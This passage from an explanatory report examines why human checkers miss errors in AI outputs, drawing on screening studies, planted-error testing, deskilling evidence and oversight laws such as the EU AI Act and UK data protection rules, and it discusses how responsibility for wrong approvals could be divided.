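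Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working breast screening service. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing a case out of place. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

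| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were visible. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Two things could have differed between the clinic and the laboratory: how well the radiologists could tell cancer from healthy tissue, and how much evidence they wanted before they flagged a case. Signal detection theory separates the two:

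discrimination = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In Evans and colleagues' data, the threshold was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists wanted more evidence when cancers were rare. Discrimination was also worse in the clinic, at 1.37 compared with 1.79 in the laboratory. If only the threshold had changed, radiologists with a false alarm rate of 27% would still have missed about 23% of the cancers. Something else about the laboratory probably helped, perhaps the lack of interruptions, though 50 cancers are too few to measure precisely how much each factor contributed.

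*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people miss more targets when targets are rare almost entirely because they demand much more evidence before reporting one. They could still tell targets from other objects about as well as when targets were common. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases in how much evidence people demanded, so the average may be exaggerated.

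When errors are rare, it can be sensible for checkers to require stronger evidence before flagging one. Suppose an odd phrase appears in 80% of wrong summaries and 10% of right ones. If half of all summaries are wrong, a summary with the phrase is wrong 89% of the time. If only 1% are wrong, a summary with the phrase is wrong 7.5% of the time, so a checker who ignores the phrase will usually be right. Checkers who go by experience will learn to ignore it, even where missing an allegation of abuse would do far more harm than a few minutes of unnecessary reading.

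Searchers also inspect fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), gives a broader explanation, tracing both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide limited attention. A dispatcher who is questioning a caller, typing notes and watching for AI alerts cannot attend fully to all three. If the AI has been right all month, looking less closely at the alerts will, on most days, do less harm than neglecting the caller or the notes. This may be why telling Skitka's students to verify every instruction made no difference, because the reminder did not free any attention for checking.

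Most of this research concerns people who search pictures for objects. Applying it to caseworkers who read AI summaries is an inference, but a reasonable one, because they are also looking for something that is usually absent.

### Planting errors among real cases

Guns and bombs are rare in passengers' bags, so airport security services use threat image projection software, which adds a stored X-ray image of one to the image of a real bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. Many countries require the software, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), and airports use the results to identify screeners who need more training. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the software less effective.

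Outsiders can hardly tell how well the system works, because performance data from US airports are classified. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite research in which detection rates rose in airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not. They also tested the principle in the laboratory. In one experiment, 81 students searched screens full of Ls and Qs for a T or an O, each of which appeared on 10% of 150 screens. In a second round, the researchers mixed in 50 more screens that all contained a target, with one letter on 80% of them and the other on 20%.

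| Target | Found without planted screens | Found with planted screens |
|---|---|---|
| Letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter planted seldom | 66.9% | 69.9% |

Only the first improvement was statistically significant. In another experiment, students became no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking suggests this was because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often.

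If managers plant only wrong names in AI summaries, caseworkers may therefore get better at noticing wrong names but not missing allegations. Managers would have to plant omissions as well, and planted errors would still not help caseworkers notice faults that nobody had thought of.

Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately whether they caught a planted target. This seems to conflict with Caruso and colleagues' finding that the prevalence effect is larger when people learn the result of every case. The explanation is probably that people who hear about every case learn that almost all of them are fine, while people who hear only about planted targets come to expect more targets.

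Planting errors for checkers to find has drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Planted cases also take up checkers' time. In the second round of Becker's experiment, a quarter of the screens were planted, which is more than any public service could spare the time to check. Two planted errors per 100 outputs would use about 2% of checkers' time, but the experiments do not show whether so few would help.

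A service must also make sure that a planted error never takes effect. Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names and blocked them from producing official reports. An ambulance service or a child protection agency would need a similar safeguard, since a planted allegation left in a child's file would itself be a serious error.

### Judging before the AI's answer appears

A wrong AI answer can change how people read the evidence. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI's marks and only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from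 only 30 readings.

The obvious remedy is to have people record a judgement before seeing the computer's suggestions. Kunar tested this with students who searched mammograms for cancers, where red boxes marked the suggestions. The students missed fewer cancers overall, and raised no more false alarms, when they searched each image before the boxes appeared than when the boxes were there from the start. In a separate experiment, students who could choose whether to see the boxes chose to see them in only 34% of trials, so an optional second opinion may go mostly unused.

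Professionals gained less from making their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, and the others saw them only after recording their own. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its findings immediately did marginally better overall, even though they followed some of its mistakes. The order mattered very little for life-threatening findings.

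Judging first took no longer, which surprised the researchers. But people who judged first made less use of good advice and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first makes most sense where following a wrong output would do much more harm than rejecting a right one, or where the checker has evidence that the AI lacks, as a social worker who has met the family does. A radiologist looking at the same image as a more accurate AI may have no such evidence.

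*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which the order of opinions seems to have mattered less. Physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, physicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

People may also search less carefully when they know help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people examined less of an image on their first look if they expected computer suggestions afterwards. To discourage this, a service could record first judgements and score them separately from final decisions.

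Another remedy is a second reader who doesn't see the first opinion, but this reader needs as much time as the first. If the second reader does see an earlier opinion, its source may matter. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI instead of a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI flagged more healthy women at the chosen setting.

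Designers can also make people pause before accepting an answer, for example by showing the AI's advice only on request or after a delay. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which such measures reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance, but slowed decisions. A delay alone may not be enough, since Becker and colleagues report that making searchers wait before answering did not eliminate the prevalence effect.

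### Explanations, confidence levels and links to sources

Experiments have mostly not found that showing checkers why an AI gave an answer helps them catch more of its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI's advice was right in about two-thirds of those cases. Varying how detailed the advice was and whether it came with a written explanation affected how often people followed correct advice, but had no detectable effect on how often they rejected wrong advice.

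Clinical studies have found similar problems. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained errors.

Explanations seem to help when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to look closely, according to a Stanford analysis cited in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). A summary that highlights the sentence behind each claim could meet the first condition, because a caseworker can read one sentence in seconds. A chart of the data streams that influenced a congestion forecast probably would not, because a traffic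 specialist would still have to work out whether the forecast was right.

Ambulance dispatchers in the Swedish trial followed the AI's advice almost equally often whether its confidence was high or low, although low confidence should prompt a closer check. A figure such as 70% also gives a checker nothing to examine. It may be more useful to the manager who decides how much time each case should get.

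Links to sources look more promising, because they lead back to the evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin conditions. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. They rated whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

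When most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported the model's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But apparent support also made physicians more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one.

| Situation | Physician thought a source supported the model | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
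| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the ratings were the physicians' own. Physicians already inclined to believe the model may have rated its sources more generously, so the links may not have caused the change of mind. The physicians also never saw the model's answers without sources, so the study cannot separate the effect of the links from that of the answers.

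Even so, these physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong, although they had judged first and then looked at the sources. A genuine source can appear to support a wrong answer, for instance if it describes a similar disease. Asking "does this source support the answer?" may also lead checkers to look for agreement. They could instead look for evidence that contradicts the answer, but Chanda and colleagues did not test that.

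### Time, targets and rank

A checker who suspects an error still has to decide whether to pursue it. Spatola argues that deferring to the AI becomes rational when time is short, managers set productivity targets and superiors approve of the system. A caseworker who doubts a summary has to reread the file, write a correction and perhaps explain the delay, when they could have accepted it and started the next case. If the summary was right, they have only lost time.

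Checkers may keep relying on AI after the pressure that led to it has eased. Spatola describes experiments in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own thinking. When the answers were later wrong, that reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors.

Rules can add to the imbalance. Allegheny County made wrong flags harder to reject by requiring call screeners to get a supervisor's approval before overriding a mandatory flag. The county may have had good reason, since leaving a child in danger is usually the worse mistake.

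Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* draws on an industry panel at a New Zealand university to describe how AI can overload reviewers. An employee with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on an unfamiliar subject, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. By Tate and Yang's account, reviewers used to do about 20% of the work on a document and now do more than 80%. Some "let it go" because they cannot keep up. Experts burn out and leave, and the junior staff who replace them may trust the AI more and approve its work faster.

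These are anecdotes, partly from private companies, and Tate and Yang give no error rates. But they were responding to New Zealand's plan to use AI in a much smaller public service, where the same pressures could easily arise. Medical researchers have also worried about checking under time pressure. Heudel, in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, cites diagnostic reversals of more than 30% in pathology when time was short.

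Checking is much faster for someone who already knows the right answer. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes the newspaper Bergens Tidende, where AI writes short versions of finished stories. An editor there estimates that the reporter who wrote the story can check the short version in a few seconds to a couple of minutes, while writing one by hand takes three to five minutes. About one in ten short versions needs a fix. By contrast, US office workers in a survey reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but was not.

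The two figures are estimates and concern different tasks, and Trattner discloses that the newspaper helps fund the research centre he directs. Still, the comparison suggests that in public services, the person who attended the meeting, took the call or examined the patient should check the output where possible, though that person may also have the least time.

Protected time is the most direct remedy for overload. Managers would schedule time for checking and limit the number of cases per shift. Checking uses up some of the time saving that justified the AI. If a summary saves a caseworker 30 minutes and a proper check takes 20, the service should base its targets on a saving of 10 minutes.

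Checkers also need authority to reject an output without a senior colleague's permission, and assurance that a mistaken rejection will not count against them. Spatola argues that a right to override has to be usable in practice as well as written down. Managers can still review rejections afterwards to look for patterns. Extra typing discouraged Beck and colleagues' participants from rejecting figures, so the screen could have a button that returns the case to someone else for correction. The button would probably increase false rejections, and the colleague would need time to deal with them.

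These remedies follow from the accounts of overwork, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for judging first or planting errors. A service could test them by giving randomly chosen teams more time per case and comparing how many planted errors each team catches.

### When skills fade

Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade applies to checkers too, since they need those skills to recognise a wrong output. The best-known evidence that medical AI erodes doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous.

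In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI for spotting growths. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

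| | Before AI arrived, without AI | After AI arrived, without AI | After AI arrived, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

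The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients examined after AI was introduced were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Workload is a more serious concern. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do much of their searching.

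The results with AI make the explanation even less certain. If doctors had lost only their unaided skill, one might expect them to find at least as many adenomas with the AI as they had before it arrived. They found fewer, though the difference was not statistically significant. A change in patients or workload would explain a fall both with and without the AI. So would a loss of skill too large for the AI to make up, but three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose that much skill.

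Others accept the result but interpret it differently. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to tasks the AI does not do, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

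Those trials are still needed. Reviews of deskilling include *The Deskilling Effect*, published in the Annals of Internal Medicine in June 2026, and Natali (2025) calls for studies that follow clinicians over time. Some of the evidence that reviewers cite instead shows the influence of bad advice, which can affect people whose skills are intact. Heudel's review of deskilling, for example, cites a 12% rise in false-positive recalls when radiologists received wrong AI prompts. Scientific American reports that 77% of physicians in a US survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but this does not show whether their skills had declined.

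The usual proposal is for staff to work regularly without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the system switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. If AI improves detection, patients examined without it are worse off. Based on the Polish figures, switching it off for 100 of every 1,000 examinations would mean doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients, although the difference between AI and non-AI days could be due to chance. Simulation avoids this problem but takes staff away from patients.

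Switching the AI off some of the time may not be enough to maintain doctors' skills. In Poland, doctors did almost half of their examinations without the AI after it was introduced, and their unaided results still fell. If the fall was a real loss of skill, ordinary work without the AI did not prevent it. Practice might work better if doctors learned what they had missed, for example from recorded examinations in which experts had already marked every growth.

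Trainees may never acquire the skill at all. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend that trainees have regular sessions without AI and formal tests of their competence. Public services that hand routine cases to AI face a similar difficulty, since people have traditionally learned to judge hard cases by working through many easy ones. Tate and Yang ask where the next generation of expert reviewers will come from if organisations stop hiring juniors.

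## What do laws and official rules require of human review?

Checkers need time, training and the authority to reject an output, and lawmakers have started to require some of these. Most rules describe what a checker must be able to do, but few require anyone to find out whether checkers catch errors.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools that prioritise emergency calls, assess claims for benefits or asylum, or identify people at a distance by their faces. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

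- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

If a tool ranks patients waiting for an ambulance, its provider might have to explain which patients the tool tends to rank wrongly and let the dispatcher choose a different one.

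The law is unusual in naming a psychological bias, automation bias, but making people aware of it is a weak remedy. In Skitka's study, teaching students about the bias did not reduce their omission errors, so a provider could meet this requirement with a good training course and still have reviewers who miss problems the AI failed to flag. A stop button also doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed a problem.

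Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The second check adds little if the second person relies on the first. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

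The European Commission's *Article 26* lists separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, but the article sets no minimum and lets deployers organise their own staff.

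None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as emergency dispatch, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in service by those dates, unless the design changes significantly. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

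A related duty, which has applied since February 2025, requires organisations to support the development of "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. The amended version adds that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### When does a decision count as automated?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for UK local government, explains that human review therefore has two roles. It helps determine whether a decision was "solely automated", and so which rules apply. If the decision was solely automated, human review is also a safeguard that people can demand.

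European and UK guidance has long tried to stop organisations from avoiding the restrictions on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a public body that almost always follows a risk score may be making automated decisions even though an official signs each one.

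The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) takes a similar position in its 2025 paper, but as practical advice rather than legal interpretation. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to apply a "presumption of automation by default", which means treating the system as if it were deciding alone. A very high rate of agreement may be a sign of such reliance. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether the officers deferred too readily or the system was usually right.

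Companies can be fined for not having adequate human review. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under Article 22 and a second article, on informing people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal.

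The UK inherited the same rule from the EU but has since rewritten it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling. The UK now generally allows solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations that make these decisions must tell people about them, let people comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention on request.

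These safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. If a council wrongly treats an official's glance as meaningful involvement, a claimant may never learn of their right to ask for a proper human review. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The same section sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. The rules on automated decisions don't apply to their decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" the result. Read literally, this requires only that a person could have intervened.

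Elsewhere, what counts as "meaningful" human involvement depends heavily on the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The ICO began consulting on new guidance at the end of March, and a statutory code of practice is to follow. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

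### Guidance for the people who run services

The ICO's existing advice on auditing AI is more specific than the statute. According to the ICO's *Human review*, reviewers should have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge a decision, and a manageable caseload. Organisations should log each override with the reason for it, test the system on samples against target accuracy rates, and report the test results to senior managers. One optional measure is "mystery shopping", which gives reviewers deliberately misleading information. This resembles the planted errors used in airport security and could show whether reviewers are paying attention.

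An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them and train their operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal. The required tests cover the AI's performance, but the memorandum doesn't require agencies to test how many of the AI's errors the overseers catch. The House members who questioned the FAA about SMART asked for some of what the memorandum requires, including safety evaluations and details of staff training.

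Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), an agency writes down what someone must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. For a low-risk internal use, the reviewer scans the output and verifies facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. Before releasing the output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". A log of reviews is optional, and sending the document or closing the ticket often counts as the record. Higher-risk uses need more detailed requirements. The facts listed for low-risk review all appear in the output, so a reviewer could follow those instructions exactly and still miss an omission.

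New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation expects more thought from reviewers in its guidance for regulators. They should understand the system well enough to question its output, and make decisions they can defend "independently of what the AI suggested". The guidance warns that automation bias can undermine human review even when it is formally in place. It recommends periodic checks on both how the AI performs and how reviewers use it, but suggests no method or standard for these checks.

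Australian government agencies have a similar standard, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 10*. It includes planning for when a human supervisor might become disengaged, and recording potentially harmful outputs so that someone can later check for false positives and false negatives.

| Rule or guidance | What it asks of the human reviewer | Evidence that the review works |
|---|---|---|
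| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to understand and override the system; competence, training, authority and support | No measurement of reviewers specified |
| UK data protection law, general rule | "Meaningful" involvement, or the safeguards apply | None specified |
| UK data protection law, intelligence services | An opportunity to influence the decision | None |
| ICO audit advice | Knowledge, authority, independence and a manageable caseload | Log of overrides; tests of the system; mystery shopping optional |
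| US federal memorandum, 2025 | Training and suitable oversight | Tests of the AI, with none specified for reviewers |
| Oregon | A named person who confirms the facts and accepts responsibility | Log and audit of the log, both optional |
| New Zealand | Questions the output and can defend the decision | Periodic checks on how reviewers use AI |
| Australia | Can intervene or override in time | Records of potentially harmful outputs |

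The UK rule for the intelligence services comes closest to requiring only that a reviewer exist. Most of the other rules also require the reviewer to be capable, and the ICO and New Zealand ask for some evidence of what reviewers do. None requires a service to measure the share of AI errors its reviewers catch, which can't be calculated even from a complete log of overrides.

A court or regulator could interpret some of these words more strictly. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a provider probably couldn't prove that without testing some overseers. But until someone enforces that interpretation, a provider can cite its manual, training course and stop button as evidence that it complies.

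### Green's argument

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can make matters worse. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required human input to be meaningful. All of them relied on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green concluded from the research that people mostly cannot do this.

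If that is right, the public does not get the promised protection. Green also argues that the promise itself does harm. An agency might never get permission to let an inaccurate or unfair tool decide who receives a benefit, but the same tool seems acceptable when it only advises an official who can overrule it. Adding the official gives the tool legitimacy without fixing it, and takes pressure off the agency and the vendor to improve or abandon it.

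The EDPS describes two cases that fit this pattern. The providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, assumed that oncologists would catch its errors, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. Some of its recommendations were unsafe. In Poland, an algorithm used between 2014 and 2019 sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

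Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision, and support its plan for human oversight with empirical evidence. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. For example, before attaching summaries of barring referrals to live cases, DBS might have had to run a trial in which some summaries left out important facts, and publish how often caseworkers noticed.

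One reply to Green is that "cannot" is too strong. Allegheny County's call screeners and the German radiologists in PRAIM caught a fair share of wrong outputs, though not enough to justify using a bad tool. This weakens Green's premise but leaves his remedy largely intact, because detection varies so much between tasks that an agency has even more reason to measure it on its own tasks.

The remedy has its own difficulties. Some evidence comes only from real use, so a strict rule would need to allow small pilots or silent trials, in which the AI runs without affecting anyone. A small council may also be unable to test checkers properly, and would then need shared tests or results from similar services. Officials who decide without AI have rarely had to prove their accuracy. If the rule requires evidence only for the new arrangement, a service could end up keeping an old one that makes more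 mistakes.

Another response is to add institutional checks around the reviewer, on the assumption that people will fail. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust". Organisations would justify each system in a detailed report, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions, publish tests of how well oversight performs and answer to the courts. Laux accepts that this would not remove the risk. Several reviewers can share the same bias, and in the experiment with recruiters and lenders, professionals put their employer's interests before fairness.

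The EDPS accepts much of Green's argument. It wants public evaluation and approval before deployment, standard measures of how well oversight works, and bans on systems that violate fundamental rights.

### Reasons to keep a person involved

A checker who catches few errors may still be worth keeping, because someone has to be able to explain and defend the decision. In New Zealand, people affected by a public body's decision can ask for the reasons under the Official Information Act 1982, and the Ministry for Regulation tells agencies to document what part AI played. Officials can give reasons that a claimant or a judge can test only if they understood the case, so this argument supports careful review but not merely signing off on a score.

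Human review probably has its best chance of finding a mistake during an appeal. Unlike a routine checker, the person who appeals usually believes something specific is wrong, knows their own circumstances and can supply evidence the system never had. But people can appeal only against decisions they know about and have a reason to dispute. A young child, for example, cannot appeal when an agency decides not to investigate.

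People can also deal with cases the designers did not foresee. The EDPS gives the example of a benefit claimant with undocumented hardship, who fits none of the system's criteria. The child protection teams that Grimon and Mills studied likewise looked beyond the risk score. Reserving people's time for such cases would use it well, if the service can recognise them.

Public acceptance is a weaker argument for human review than it may seem. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes an experiment in which 2,143 people in the UK chose between systems for processing visas and parking permits. More human involvement and a way to appeal tended to make a system more acceptable, but accuracy and cost mattered more. For parking permits, people preferred limited human input when officials would otherwise have had a lot of discretion.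 The systems were imaginary, and people might value a human decision more when a child's safety is at stake. Still, the results give a service little reason to add a reviewer who makes its decisions less accurate just to reassure people.

### Who answers for a wrong approval?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs blame that might otherwise damage the technology's reputation, which is protected "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The failure looks like the operator's fault because they were present and had formal authority, even if they had little real control.

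In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recounts that US investigators found this had impaired her ability to act in time, and that Uber's system had not done enough to ensure she was paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. She was clearly at fault, but Uber had also asked her to monitor a machine that seldom needs help, which people do badly.

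The rules on AI mostly hold organisations accountable. The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers, and the Dutch authority fined Uber as a company. The Ministry for Regulation places accountability with the organisation and the legally authorised decision-maker. Oregon's "it's on me" wording places responsibility on the individual, which may encourage careful reading, but it doesn't address whether that person had the time or evidence to find the error. Even where the law holds the organisation accountable, an employer can discipline a checker, and a doctor or social worker may have to answer to a professional regulator.

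Fear of blame can distort human review. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system in case it later proves right. If they follow a wrong recommendation, they at least don't bear the blame alone. A service that punishes mistaken overrides more than mistaken approvals will probably get fewer overrides, including correct ones.

Blaming individual checkers is also hard to justify when managers could have predicted the errors. In the invented service with the weaker AI, managers could calculate before it opened that checkers would miss about 120 errors in every 10,000 outputs. Each missed error will be recorded under a checker's name, but the managers either accepted that number or never calculated it.

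It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party could control. A checker who had 20 minutes and the original file but approved a summary without opening the file should answer for that. If the checker had only two minutes, the manager who set the caseload should answer instead. A provider should answer for a fault it knew about and did not disclose, and senior officials should answer for relying on a check that nobody had tested.

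To divide responsibility in this way, investigators need to know what the checker saw and did, and how long the checker had. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short, because a cancer that a screening programme missed can take two years to appear and a child's injuries may be discovered even later.
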